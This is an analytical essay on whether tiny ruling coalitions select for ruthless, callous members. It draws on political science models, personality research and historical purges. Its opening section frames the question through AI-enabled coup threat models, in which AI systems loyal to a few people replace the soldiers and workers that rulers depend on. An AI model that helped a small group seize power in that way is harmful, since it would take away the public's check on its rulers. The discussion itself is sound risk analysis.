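# Personality traits of people who seize and hold power in very small coalitions

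## Very small ruling groups and how personality is measured

Some struggles for power end with the losers in prison, in exile or dead. Biographers have long written about the winners, and psychologists and political scientists have more recently tried to measure what these winners have in common. Usually one winner ends up in charge, but sometimes a few share supreme power, as in a junta or a triumvirate, and have to deal with each other. One argument is that the traits that help a person win a ruthless contest also make him or her a bad partner afterwards, so a group of such winners will tend to break up or fall under the control of one member.

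### How small is very small

A tiny ruling group is a handful of people who share supreme power and need no wider public, party or army to keep it. Political scientists mostly study broader groups. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik uses *ruling coalition* for the people who back a dictator and, together with him, have enough power to keep the regime alive. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, his coalition included his father's old comrades-in-arms, business elites and Baath Party officials. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) use *winning coalition* for the supporters a ruler cannot lose without losing office. They call Saddam Hussein's tiny, since he depended on his close kinsmen and the Republican Guard. But the Republican Guard was an army corps of tens of thousands of men who could in principle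 have refused an order.

The smaller group is worth taking seriously because of AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, any of whom can strike or change sides. It argues that machines loyal to one person or a few could replace all of them, and later the rulers' closest allies too. The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and robots that can do the work of soldiers and labourers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, makes a more limited claim, about disrupting a state rather than ruling it. It says that once rival developers have systems comparable to Mythos, an AI model with strong hacking abilities, fewer people will be needed to cause targeted political disruption. Nobody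 has yet ruled without human support, so any forecast about such a group has to draw on evidence about other groups.

### Character, incentives, or power itself

Suppose a ruler has an old comrade shot. One explanation is that he is that sort of man. A trait is a fairly stable difference between people in how they tend to think, feel and act, and Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, think that the traits of individual rulers can make a substantial difference, at least in autocracies. They point to Stalin, who turned on former comrades again and again. They also point to Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who rose within rather autocratic systems and still enacted relatively beneficial policies. If the system did all the work, these men should have behaved more alike. (The systems differed too, of course, which is why a handful of examples cannot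 settle much.)

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues develop a rival explanation based on incentives. A ruler can spend his revenue on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private favours for his supporters. When he has few supporters, each gets a large share of the favours. If he spends the money on schools instead, a challenger can offer those supporters a better deal, and they desert the ruler. So a public-spirited ruler with a small coalition tends to lose power, and civic-mindedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good policy.

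Loyalty also depends on the size of the winning coalition relative to the selectorate, which is everyone who has some chance of joining the coalition. When the coalition is small and the selectorate large, a supporter who deserts has little hope of a place under the next ruler, so he stays loyal. In a junta, the selectorate is small too, so a deserter has a better chance of a place and loyalty is weaker. This reasoning does not depend on anyone's character. It may not apply well to very small groups, though. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of selectorate theory, questions how useful these concepts are in autocracies where formal institutions for handing over power are missing or do not matter, and a tiny ruling group could easily be such a case.

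Power may also change the person who holds it. Years of command and flattery might make someone callous. The rival explanation is a selection effect, in which winners differ from other people only because the contest favors those who already have certain traits. To distinguish the two, researchers need to observe the same people before and after they gain power, or assign power at random in an experiment.

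Stalin's career fits all of these accounts. According to Svolik, he began as the first among equals and over time gained enough power that his allies could no longer threaten him. He may always have been ruthless and been waiting for his chance, his allies may have lost their one means of deterring him, or the office may have changed him. We can't tell which from his biography alone, and the same is true of most rulers.

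### Measuring personality

Testing whether character explains who seizes and holds power requires a way to measure character. The most common scheme, the Big Five, measures the degree to which a person shows extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and distress). Agreeableness, which runs from quarrelsome, cold and selfish to considerate and trusting, seems the most obviously relevant to who can share power.

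Agreeableness is a slightly imprecise guide to how generous or cooperative people are. In an analysis of over 90,000 people, summarised in Neuroscience News' *The Psychology Behind Why Some People Give More Than Others*, agreeable people were more inclined to donate money, but extraverts were more likely to volunteer their time. Hilbig, Glöckner and Zettler (2014), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, describe earlier work linking agreeableness to cooperation as somewhat inconsistent. In two studies and a reanalysis, they found that Honesty-Humility, a trait in the six-factor HEXACO model, consistently predicted how generously people divided things between themselves and others when the decisions had real consequences.

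Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* describes people who score low on Honesty-Humility as willing to flatter others to get what they want, inclined to break rules for profit and strongly convinced of their own importance. High scorers avoid manipulating others and feel no special entitlement to status. HEXACO has a separate Agreeableness scale, which has more to do with temper and forgiveness. It includes the item "I rarely hold a grudge, even against people who have badly wronged me," reproduced in UBC Sauder's *HEXACO Personality Inventory (HEXACO PI)*. A person can therefore be slow to anger and still cheat. This distinction is useful for studying a ruling group because manipulative members would cause different problems from quick-tempered ones. Researchers also use scales for the dark triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) and for dominance, the wish for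 rank through control and intimidation.

The easiest way to measure personality is to ask people about themselves, but rulers do not fill in questionnaires for psychologists. Self-reports also work badly with a clever person who wants power, though they work tolerably well with volunteers who have nothing to gain by lying. Althaus and Baumann note that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

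A researcher can instead ask people who know the subject. The HEXACO inventory has both a self-report form and an observer form. Informants see behaviour that the subject would not admit to, but the subject may have charmed or bribed them. People around a ruler are also afraid, and the informants who have escaped that fear are often exiles with grudges.

The remaining method is rating from a distance, in which experts fill in the questionnaire about someone they may never have met. It is often the only option for rulers who are dead or well guarded. Hindsight can bias these ratings. Althaus and Baumann concede that journalists and historians may notice more dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. The ratings can also be circular. If an expert rates a man as callous because he killed his colleagues, the rating cannot then explain why he killed them.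 Ratings based on a person's conduct before he took power largely avoid this problem, but they rest on less evidence.

A few tests hide what they measure from the people taking them, but Althaus and Baumann found, on what they call a cursory reading, that these tests had low validity. Another problem they raise is that much research on psychopathy uses prison inmates, people who got caught. People who are just as callous but have better self-control may never come to a psychologist's attention, and they are more likely to reach high office.

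Random noise in a questionnaire makes a real link between a trait and an outcome look weaker than it is, while hindsight in expert ratings exaggerates a link or creates a false one. A modest result from self-reports may therefore deserve more credit than a striking one from experts who already knew the outcome.

### What a correlation means in practice

Psychologists usually express such links as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that the two quantities have no straight-line relationship. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, explain a way to picture other values. Suppose 100 junior officers are above the midpoint in dominance, 100 are below it, and half of the 200 go on to command. If r = 0, 50 of the dominant officers and 50 of the others reach command. For other values, the number of dominant officers who do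 so is 50 + 100r/2, so r = 0.1 means 55 dominant officers and 45 others, and r = 0.3 means 65 and 35. For traits that vary by degree, dividing by 3 instead of 2 is more accurate, which gives roughly 53 and 47 for r = 0.1, and 60 and 40 for r = 0.3.

For comparison, the correlation between taking an antihistamine and relief from a runny nose is about 0.11, and the correlation between being male and weighing more is about 0.26. The average published effect in social psychology is around 0.21, which is probably too high because journals prefer striking results. Funder and Ozer call 0.3 large and treat anything above 0.4 with suspicion. They also object to squaring the correlation, which turns 0.3 into "9% of the variance" and makes a useful finding sound trivial.

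Small correlations can matter when their effects add up over many occasions. A baseball player's skill correlates at only about 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat, but he gets about 550 turns in a season, and by the end his skill is clear. Members of a small ruling group would also meet repeatedly, so the effects of being slightly more willing to deceive could add up. Funder and Ozer warn that not every effect accumulates, since people sometimes adjust. In a ruling group, one betrayal might also end the repeated meetings.

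A small correlation between a trait and success can also matter when selection is extreme. Suppose a trait correlates at r with success in the contest, and both follow a bell curve. The winners' average distance above the mean on the trait is then r times their average distance above the mean in success, with both measured in standard deviations (about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean). The top one in a million are about five standard deviations above the mean in success. With r = 0.1, they would average half a standard deviation above the mean on the trait, higher than about 69% of people. With r = 0.3, they would average one and a half, higher than about 93%. Nobody knows whether the bell curve holds that far out, and luck can outweigh everything else in a single contest. Still, a weak correlation would make winners somewhat unusual on average, with plenty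 of exceptions, while a moderate one would mean that most winners score well above average on the trait.

### The four-step argument

The gloomy answer rests on four premises:

1. Ruthless contests for supreme power favour people who are dominant, callous and prone to take risks.
2. The winners therefore have these traits to an unusual degree.
3. People with these traits cooperate badly with one another.
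4. A tiny group that AI has freed from needing anyone else has nothing left to hold it together.

Studies that measured people's traits early and then recorded who rose could support the first premise, especially if they covered settings where the rules were weak and losing was dangerous. Evidence that patient alliance-builders did better would weaken it. Some rulers also come to power without competing for it. Svolik recounts that Bashar al-Asad was training in London as an eye doctor until his elder brother, the intended heir, died in a car accident.

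Testing the second premise requires comparing dictators with the rivals they defeated. Showing that dictators are more callous than the average citizen would not establish that the final struggle favored callousness, because the rivals may have been just as callous. The strongest evidence would be a difference between winners and losers that was visible before anybody won. If the difference appears only afterwards, that suggests holding power caused it.

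Many experiments already bear on the third premise. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and prosocial behavior*, pooled 770 studies of six economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Correlations between traits and prosocial behaviour ran from −0.18 to 0.26, and the traits that mattered most prominently were those that bear on exploiting a partner. Under the simple rule, a correlation of 0.26 gives a split of 63 to 37. So character has a moderate effect on cooperation among people who were not competing to rule a country. The premise also concerns how callous people deal with each other, which an experiment that puts one of them among trusting strangers does not test. The premise would be in doubt if callous people kept their bargains whenever they expected to meet again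 and the other side could retaliate.

The record of dictatorships gives some support to the fourth premise. Svolik stresses that no independent authority can enforce deals between dictators and their allies, and that violence is always available as a last resort. He counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of exit was clear. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. The count leaves out leaders who died in office or handed over power according to the rules, so it does not give the odds that a ruling circle will turn on its leader.

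*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises data on regimes from 1789 to 2020. With the number of supporters held constant, the yearly risk of breakdown is about 10% for a regime that rests on one social group and under 4% for one that rests on ten or more. A numerically larger coalition lowers the risk of popular uprisings, but it does not appear to lower the risk of coups. This makes it hard to infer whether a circle of only a handful of people would be more dangerous to its own members, because a group with its own machines might have little to fear from an uprising.

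A few rulers can also restrain each other without outside help. According to Svolik, regular meetings under formal rules, such as those of China's Politburo Standing Committee, let members see early when one of them is taking more than his share. But the others must still act together to stop him. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that members of a regime can lose their influence over a dictator when they lack cohesion, even where power-sharing is widespread. If callous people cannot trust each other enough to combine, the strongest of them may win. Small groups that stayed together through kinship, shared belief or a balance of fear, with little outside pressure, would be evidence against the fourth premise.

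Even a long list of ruling groups that fell apart would not show whether their members' character contributed, because Svolik's argument about unenforceable deals applies to decent people too. A better test would compare groups in similar positions whose members differed in character.

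## How a contest for power selects for character

The first premise of the four-step argument is that ruthless contests favour dominant, callous and risk-prone people. Such people may be keener than others to enter a contest, or they may be better at surviving once they are in it. The same sort of person ends up in charge either way, but the two claims need different evidence. A historian would test the first by comparing the officers who joined a plot with the colleagues who stayed out of it, and the second by comparing the plotters with one another.

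### The arithmetic of entry and survival

Suppose that every member of an elite is either ruthless or not. (Real people differ by degree, but two groups make the sums easier.) The odds of ruthlessness are the number of ruthless people divided by the number of everyone else. Entry and survival then combine by multiplication:

final odds = starting odds × (entry rate of the ruthless ÷ entry rate of the others) × (survival rate of the ruthless ÷ survival rate of the others)ⁿ

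Here n is the number of rounds, such as purges, that a person must survive. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence.

In a hypothetical elite of 1,000 members, 20 are ruthless. Half of the ruthless members enter the struggle for power, but only a tenth of the others do. That makes 10 ruthless contestants and 98 others, which raises the ruthless share from 2% to about 9%. Four purges follow, and in each one a ruthless contestant has a 60% chance of surviving, while anyone else has a 40% chance. On average, 1.3 ruthless people and 2.5 others survive all four purges, so about 34% of the survivors are ruthless.

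If three people share power and each independently has this 34% chance of being ruthless, there is about a 71% chance that at least one of them is ruthless and about a 27% chance that at least two are. The 27% matters more for the four-step argument, because its third premise is about how ruthless people treat each other.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one thing in the example and leaves the rest alone.

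| Change to the example | Ruthless share of survivors | At least one in a group of three | At least two in a group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 71% | 27% |
| Everyone is equally likely to enter | 9% | 26% | 2% |
| Everyone is equally likely to survive | 9% | 25% | 2% |
| Survival is 55% against 45% | 19% | 46% | 9% |
| Survival is 90% against 80% | 14% | 37% | 5% |
| Survival is 40% against 60% | 2% | 6% | 0.1% |
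| 50 of the 1,000 are ruthless at the start | 57% | 92% | 61% |

If only one of the two filters operates, the share of ruthless people reaches about 9%, and a group of three will almost never contain two of them. The argument therefore holds only if both filters operate, or if one is much stronger than in the example.

Mild purges select weakly for ruthlessness because the odds that a remaining member is ruthless depend on the ratio of survival rates. If 10% of the ruthless and 20% of the others lose their places, those odds rise by a factor of only 1.125 (90% divided by 80%), even though the others were twice as likely to fall. A bloody purge that 20% of the ruthless and 10% of the others survive would double the odds in a single round.

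In the row with 40% against 60%, the others gang up on anyone who looks dangerous. Four such purges almost exactly cancel the effect of entry and return the ruthless share to its original 2%.

More rounds strengthen the selection but leave fewer contestants. Eight purges at the original rates would raise the ruthless share to 72%, but would leave an average of 0.2 people from the 108 who entered. A regime that purges this often has to keep recruiting, and its recruits have been through fewer rounds than the veterans.

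The formula also assumes that ruthlessness helps equally in every round, which seems doubtful. People who are easy to intimidate are likely to be eliminated first, so by the last round the ruthless may mostly be facing each other, and ruthlessness then gives no one an advantage.

Real numbers are also hard to estimate. Entry rates are especially hard because historians can often find out who took part in a coup, but rarely know who considered joining and didn't.

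### Hayek's case for adverse selection

The best-known argument that both filters favour bad people comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that the Nazi system itself would sooner or later bring the unscrupulous to the top. He was rejecting the comforting belief that the regime was vile because thugs happened to found it, and that decent people could have run the same system for the good of all.

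Part of the chapter is about how a would-be dictator builds a mass following, a large group that agrees on what it wants. Hayek thought that educated people disagree too much about values to form such a group, so the dictator has to look for it among people with lower standards. The dictator then adds the gullible, who will accept any creed they hear loudly and often enough, and unites everyone through hatred of an enemy, because people agree more easily on whom to hate than on what to build. This part has little bearing on a tiny ruling group, which by definition needs no mass party.

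The rest of the chapter is about officials, and it applies better here. Hayek argues that high office in a totalitarian state has little to offer a person with ordinary moral beliefs. The work is often distasteful, the risks are high, and the official gives up most of his private life and independence. In return he gets power, the pleasure of being obeyed and a place in an immensely powerful machine. People who care little for these things will stay away.

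Friedrich Hayek argues in The Road to Serfdom that a totalitarian state has many jobs that involve cruelty, deception and spying, and needs people who will do them well. Officials who refuse do not rise, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power." He cites the economist Frank Knight, who thought people in power were about as likely to dislike using it as an extremely tender-hearted person was to get the job of whipping-master on a slave plantation.

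Hayek's argument is quite convincing as an account of what certain jobs require. A man who cannot bear to sign death warrants will not last long in a post where he has to sign them every week. But Hayek did not count cases or compare the people who rose with those who did not, so the chapter doesn't show how strong the effect is. The argument also fits the head of a secret police better than the winner of a quick coup, who may have had to do only one terrible thing, or may have had others do it.

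People can also be willing to do terrible things out of unselfish devotion to an ideal, rather than callousness. Hayek accepted that this was often why ordinary supporters of these regimes approved of atrocities. He denied that it could be true of the people who guide policy, since they must be ready to break every moral rule they have ever known, but a sincere fanatic might be ready to do that too.

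The ideal official Hayek describes has no convictions of his own and is completely committed to the leader personally. He is unprincipled but also obedient, which makes him an odd candidate for supreme power. Hayek therefore predicts unscrupulous people throughout the upper ranks, but not that they will all be bold or domineering.

### Fourteen years in American workplaces

The most careful test of whether being unpleasant helps people gain power looked at ordinary workplaces and found no advantage. In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) measured the personalities of students at American universities and followed them up in 2018, at least 10 years later and about 14 on average. Because they measured personality first, holding power could not have caused any differences they found. They also registered their analysis plans in advance, which makes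 it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

The first study had 457 participants, who reported how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward and punish subordinates, and how high they ranked in the hierarchy. The second had 214 new participants, and 540 of their co-workers also rated their influence and behaviour.

Disagreeableness, the low end of agreeableness, barely predicted who gained power. Its standardised coefficients were 0.045 in the first study and 0.020 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Extraversion's coefficients were 0.25 and 0.24, both clearly above zero. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones.

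These coefficients can be treated roughly as correlations, so the bell-curve rule for extreme selection can estimate their effect at the very top. If the results held all the way up to a one-in-a-million position, the people there would on average be more extraverted than about 90% of the population, but more disagreeable than only about 59%. At the top of the first study's margin of error, the figure for disagreeableness would be about 76%. So a result that shows no clear effect of disagreeableness in an office is still compatible with noticeably more disagreeable people at the very top, although nobody followed the participants anywhere near that far.

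The second study also suggests why disagreeable people gained so little. Anderson and colleagues sorted behaviour at work into aggressive, communal, competent and political behaviour. Political behaviour includes building alliances with important people. *Selfish and combative people don't actually get ahead at work* (Reynolds, 2020) gives some of the questionnaire items, such as "I am willing to bully others to achieve important goals" for aggressive behaviour and "I care about others' wellbeing" for communal behaviour. All four kinds correlated with having more power, at 0.21 for aggressive behaviour, 0.36 for communal, 0.45 for competent and 0.49 for political.

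People who had been disagreeable as students were more aggressive at work 14 years later (a correlation of 0.22) and less communal (−0.23). The researchers estimated that disagreeable people gained some power through aggression and intimidation (+0.11) but lost roughly as much through being less generous and having poorer relations with the people around them (−0.16).

This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time. Some participants may have become intimidating only after they were promoted. Co-workers may also rate a powerful colleague as more competent and kinder than he is.

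Disagreeable people had no detectable advantage in more combative workplaces, as measured by participants' ratings of how harsh, suspicious, selfish and so on their workplace was. Hayek's defenders could expect such an advantage, on the view that a decent office rewards decency and a nasty one would not. The first study estimated the advantage at 0.069, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.16, and the second at 0.03, with a wider margin. The estimates slightly favour Hayek's view, but they are too uncertain to be strong evidence for it. The workplaces were also fairly gentle. On a scale from 1 to 7, average combativeness in the first study was about 3, and a workplace one standard deviation nastier scored only 4.2.

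Disagreeableness is also a broad trait that includes both quarrelsomeness and callousness. Its separate facets were just as unrelated to power, which makes this breadth less of a problem. Still, exploitation and bad temper are distinct enough that the HEXACO model separates them, and meta-analyses of dark traits and leader emergence (whether a person comes to lead at all) use scales that are closer to what Hayek had in mind.

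The study supports only part of the first premise. Assertive people did rise, which fits the claim about dominance in a mild sense of the word. Callous and manipulative people rose no faster or slower than others, so they were no rarer among the powerful than anywhere else.

### How far offices resemble coups

Someone who loses a struggle for supreme power may be killed, whereas someone who misses a promotion usually keeps his job. That danger should deter cautious people and those with families to protect, leaving people who like risk or want power very badly. The workplace study could hardly have detected this effect, since it followed graduates who had taken ordinary jobs, so its null result is not evidence against a strong entry filter in coups.

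Aggression may also backfire less in a coup than in an office. The victims of an office bully can complain to his boss, withhold their help or find another job, which is probably how disagreeable people lose what they gain by intimidation. A dictator has no boss, and imprisoned rivals can't retaliate by withholding help. Anderson and colleagues asked whether disagreeableness might be an advantage in organisations where social relationships matter little, and whether it might help people keep power even if it doesn't help them get it.

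A coup depends on trust more than a promotion does. Goldring and Matthews (2021) point out in *To Purge or Not to Purge?* that a seizure of power starts with a conspiracy. The plotters have to trust one another with a secret that could get them all killed, and nobody wants to share it with someone known for betraying friends. At this stage, losing allies ought to hurt a callous person's chances more than it would in an office.

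New rulers need their fellow plotters less once they have won. Goldring and Matthews assembled data on civilian and military elites in 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020, and found that dictators were more likely to purge people who had entered the inner circle when the regime began than people who joined later. The founders had bargained for their posts when the ruler needed them, filled their departments with their own supporters and already knew which of the others they could trust, while later arrivals owed their places to the ruler.

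Goldring and Matthews (2024) argue in *Brothers in Arms No Longer* that dictators who came to power through a coup can gain from purging those who helped them. They add that purging men who command force also deprives the ruler of people he needs against outside threats.

So the formula's fixed survival ratio is probably wrong for coups. Suppose that ruthless people have a 40% chance of surviving each of two rounds of plotting, against 60% for everyone else, and that these odds reverse in the two purges that follow the victory. The ruthless then make up about 9% of the survivors, the same share as on entry. A person can do well in both phases by being a reliable friend until he no longer needs his friends. An agreeableness scale may miss him because he is not quarrelsome, so Honesty-Humility looks like the better measure. This fits the findings from the American workplaces, where political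 behaviour had the strongest link to power and disagreeable people were no better at it than anyone else.

Baturo and Olar (2026) conclude that autocrats survive through more mundane management of their elites, such as dismissals and reshuffles, than accounts centred on conflict imply. Where the usual penalty is a worse job, each round selects weakly, as in the table's row with 90% against 80%, and there is less danger to keep cautious people out.

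Real contests for supreme power probably favour callous people more than offices do, and much of the difference probably comes from who is willing to enter. The size of the difference is a guess, because the office result is good evidence only about offices, and Hayek's argument, which does concern contests for power, has no measurements behind it.

### Why rulers keep loyal and timid followers

One person often comes out ahead early in the contest and then decides who else survives. He looks for different traits in colleagues from those that brought him to the top.

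Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice in "Dictators and Their Viziers". According to Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, it was the first formal model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a ruler has a vizier, or chief minister, and an outside enemy who wants the vizier's help in overthrowing the ruler. A competent vizier does better work, but he is also better at judging which enemies are likely to win, and therefore when treason would benefit him.

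Suppose half of all plots are strong and succeed 80% of the time if the vizier joins, while the other half are weak and succeed 10% of the time. The vizier gains as much from a successful plot as he loses from a failed one, so he should join whenever the chance of success is above 50%. A mediocre vizier cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, so he gives every plot a 45% chance and stays loyal. A competent vizier recognises the strong plots and joins them. Only the competent vizier is dangerous, even though both men have the same goals and morals. The ruler may well prefer the mediocre one, and the more exposed he is to plots, the more competence he will give up.

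In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often of little use for precise forecasts. The model isn't directly about personality, but it implies that a ruler will remove people who are able to betray him. Boldness and independence, like intelligence, give a person that ability.

Gehlbach and two co-authors have since built a model in which the right-hand man can seize power and the ruler can choose not to have one. Gehlbach names three outcomes after historical rulers and ministers. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular deputy, which the model predicts when a ruler is too incompetent to be confident of winning a fight against one. Stalin had Vyacheslav Molotov, who was capable but far less brilliant than Trotsky. Kemal Atatürk, who was very able, could rely on the equally gifted İsmet İnönü, but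 Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptions. According to the paper's abstract, in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), one reason competent agents are more tempted to attempt a coup is that they would be better at preventing later coups against themselves.

There is some evidence that rulers behave like this. *Mao's last revolution* (Bai and Zhou, 2019) uses biographical data on members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee from 1945 to 1982. The results suggest that during the Cultural Revolution Mao purged competent members and replaced them with mediocre ones, and that capable young members were at particular risk. One possible reason is that the young could hope to work for Mao's successor, so they had less reason to put effort into loyalty.

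*Purging to transform the post-colonial state* traces the careers of 674 high-ranking officials in Egypt after the coup of 1952. The new regime was most likely to purge officials with ties to the deposed king and those in very senior posts, but it tended to keep experienced bureaucrats and university graduates. An able civil servant who runs the irrigation system is useful and cannot easily stage a coup. Rulers seem to purge people for the threat they pose more than for their talent, and talented people without a power base are less of a threat. A ruler who could get expert work from machines would have less reason to tolerate talented people who do have a power base.

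A current case shows how hard it can be to tell what a purge selects for. China's Central Military Commission, the country's supreme military command body, used to have seven members. On 28 August 2026, China removed generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from it after investigations into suspected serious violations of discipline and law. That left two active members, one of them President Xi Jinping, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported.

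Zhang had a long personal relationship with Xi. In Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026), the former CIA analyst Dennis Wilder says another dismissal that week, of Xi's former aide Zhong Shaojun, fits a pattern of purging subordinates who seem loyal. The political scientist Victor Shih says Zhong simply gave in to the temptation of the huge procurement budgets that pass through the commission.

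The other remaining member is Zhang Shengmin, who has overseen the military purges and spent much of his career in discipline inspection, according to Business Standard's *China's disappearing generals show Xi Jinping's deepening grip on military* (2026). He may have survived because he is tough, because he is loyal, or because he never had a combat command from which to threaten anyone. These explanations imply different things about his character, and we cannot tell from his survival alone which is right.

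A ruler who chooses his colleagues greatly changes the make-up of a small group. In the example with three people sharing power, every seat had a 34% chance of going to someone ruthless. Suppose instead that only the top seat has that chance, and the ruler picks his two colleagues from people who have survived four purges. If 40% of ruthless people and 60% of others survive each purge, each colleague has only a 2% chance of being ruthless. The chance that the group has at least one ruthless member falls from 71% to about 37%, and the chance that it has two or more falls from 27% to a little over 1%.

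A surviving group may therefore consist of one ruthless person and several cautious ones. The survivors of Stalin's purges, including Molotov, have often been seen this way. The third premise would then hardly apply, because the leader would have no other ruthless person to quarrel with. The others might obey him for years out of fear.

A ruler who purges threats has no reason to remove a callous man who never takes risks, and he has good reason to keep him if Hayek was right that dictatorships need people willing to do cruel things. The ruler also can't be sure what anyone intends, so he keeps people who seem harmless. An ambitious man who knows this will take care to seem harmless until the ruler weakens or dies.

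## Dominance motivation and the treatment of rivals

In the model of the ruler and his vizier, any ruler who fears a plot has reason to prefer a mediocre deputy, whatever his character. Rulers might still differ in how readily they turn on able colleagues, perhaps partly because some enjoy being in command more than others. The psychologist Jon Maner and several co-authors have tested this idea by putting students in charge of small groups, telling them that one member was unusually talented, and recording how they treated that person.

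### Dominance and prestige

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguished two sources of high rank. Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, while prestige rests on deference that people give freely. They traced prestige to learning, arguing that people benefit from copying the most successful person around, and that they flatter and defer to him so that he will let them stay close enough to learn.

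Maner and Case (2016) built on this distinction in *Dominance and Prestige*. A dominant person demands deference and gets it by intimidating others and controlling rewards and punishments. A prestigious person gets it by having knowledge or skills that the group values, and cannot force anyone to go on admiring him. People who seek rank through dominance join coalitions while they are useful and sometimes coerce their allies into staying, whereas people who seek prestige form genuine and lasting relationships. If this is right, two dominant officers who carried out a coup together may each have regarded the partnership as temporary from the start.

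Maner and his colleagues measure the kind of rank people want, which can differ from the rank they have. Dominance motivation is the wish for rank through control, intimidation and command. Its questionnaire items include "I would enjoy having authority over people" and "I like to give orders and get things going." Prestige motivation is the wish for rank through respect and admiration that others give freely. Its items include "I like to be admired for my achievements" and one about enjoying being asked for advice. The two dominance items quoted here are mild enough that many good head teachers would agree with both.

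Dominance and prestige motivation often go together, with correlations between about 0.30 and 0.65 in the group's own studies. By Funder and Ozer's rule for traits that vary by degree, that means 60 to 72 of every 100 people above the midpoint in dominance motivation are also above it in prestige motivation. The researchers therefore analyzed both scores together to estimate the effect of wanting command among people with the same desire for admiration. This is a sensible way to separate the motives, but a man who badly wants both may feel conflicted.

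Dominance and prestige can both bring influence, at least among strangers. Cheng et al. (2013) had people who had never met complete a task together and then judge one another. Dominant members and prestigious members both had more influence than the rest, although the others did not much like the dominant ones. In the 14-year workplace study, by contrast, aggression brought disagreeable people no clear net gain. How long people have known each other may explain some of the difference. Maner and Case suggest that people who have just met can mistake a dominant manner for expertise, and they expect prestige to count for more in groups that stay together.

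### How leaders treated the ablest member

In a typical experiment, some students learned that they would lead a group, direct its work, evaluate the members and hand out the rewards. Leaders with stable power could not lose their position, while leaders with unstable power heard that roles might change during the session. In a third condition, everyone had equal authority. The researchers then let slip that one member was especially good at the task.

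In five experiments reported in *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010), most leaders did what was good for the group. The exceptions were leaders with high dominance motivation whose power was unstable. In a puzzle-building task, these leaders tended to make the talented member the timer, who held a stopwatch, rather than the builder or the director, who gave instructions. When more people had supposedly turned up than the task required, they tended to send the talented member away and keep an inept one. When they held clues that would have helped the group, they kept most of the best ones to themselves.

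Maner and Case also describe their four 2014 experiments on how leaders deal with possible alliances. Dominance-motivated leaders with unstable power limited the messages that the talented member could exchange with the others, but let less skilled members talk freely. They put the talented member in a room alone, even after hearing that the group would do better face to face, and paired that person with someone whose personality was supposed to clash. In one experiment, leaders chose between a way of working that kept strictly to the task and one that let members get to know each other. The researchers had described the two as equally effective, so leaders who chose the task-only method had no reason to expect better performance from it. They probably chose it to prevent friendships from forming.

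Some leaders kept the rival close instead. In *On keeping your enemies close* (2012), Mead and Maner found that dominance-motivated leaders sought to stay near group members who threatened them. In one experiment, dominance-motivated participants placed their chair about 5 inches from a talented partner's when they led but could lose their position, and about 25 inches away when the two had equal rank. Those who felt more threatened sat closer. A ruler who gives a rival a nearby office may therefore be doing so to watch him rather than to honour him.

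Leaders with high prestige motivation, by contrast, shared their clues, gave the talented member an influential role and encouraged contact with the rest of the group. But Maner and Case report that such leaders went against their own first judgement to please subordinates who would see the decision, and kept to it when the decision was private. A wish for admiration restrains a ruler only towards people whose opinion he cares about, and a few courtiers may give him all the admiration he wants.

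### How strong the evidence is

The talented subordinates and the groups in the 2014 experiments were fictitious. Wilson, in *Why Groups Fail*, points out that the participants were students who were earning course credit and had very little reason to care about the outcome, and that the researchers deceived them. He still admires the experiments because they compare different kinds of people in precisely varied situations.

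Those comparisons also help address the worry that participants did what they thought the researchers wanted. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a critical review, warns of such demand effects in much experimental work on power. To produce Maner's results this way, students would have had to guess that the researchers expected sabotage only from people who had agreed with certain questionnaire items, and only when roles could change. That seems unlikely, though a student who hears that leaders can lose their place and that one member is brilliant might well guess that the researchers expect sabotage.

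According to the same review, many field studies leave room for selection effects. Maner and his colleagues largely avoided this problem by assigning the positions themselves. Outside the laboratory, many people who want power seek out leadership roles, while people who want respect may be happier in less flashy jobs, as Maner says in Kellogg Insight's *Why Bad Bosses Sabotage Their Teams* (2015). The students who behaved worst may therefore resemble real leaders more closely than the average student does.

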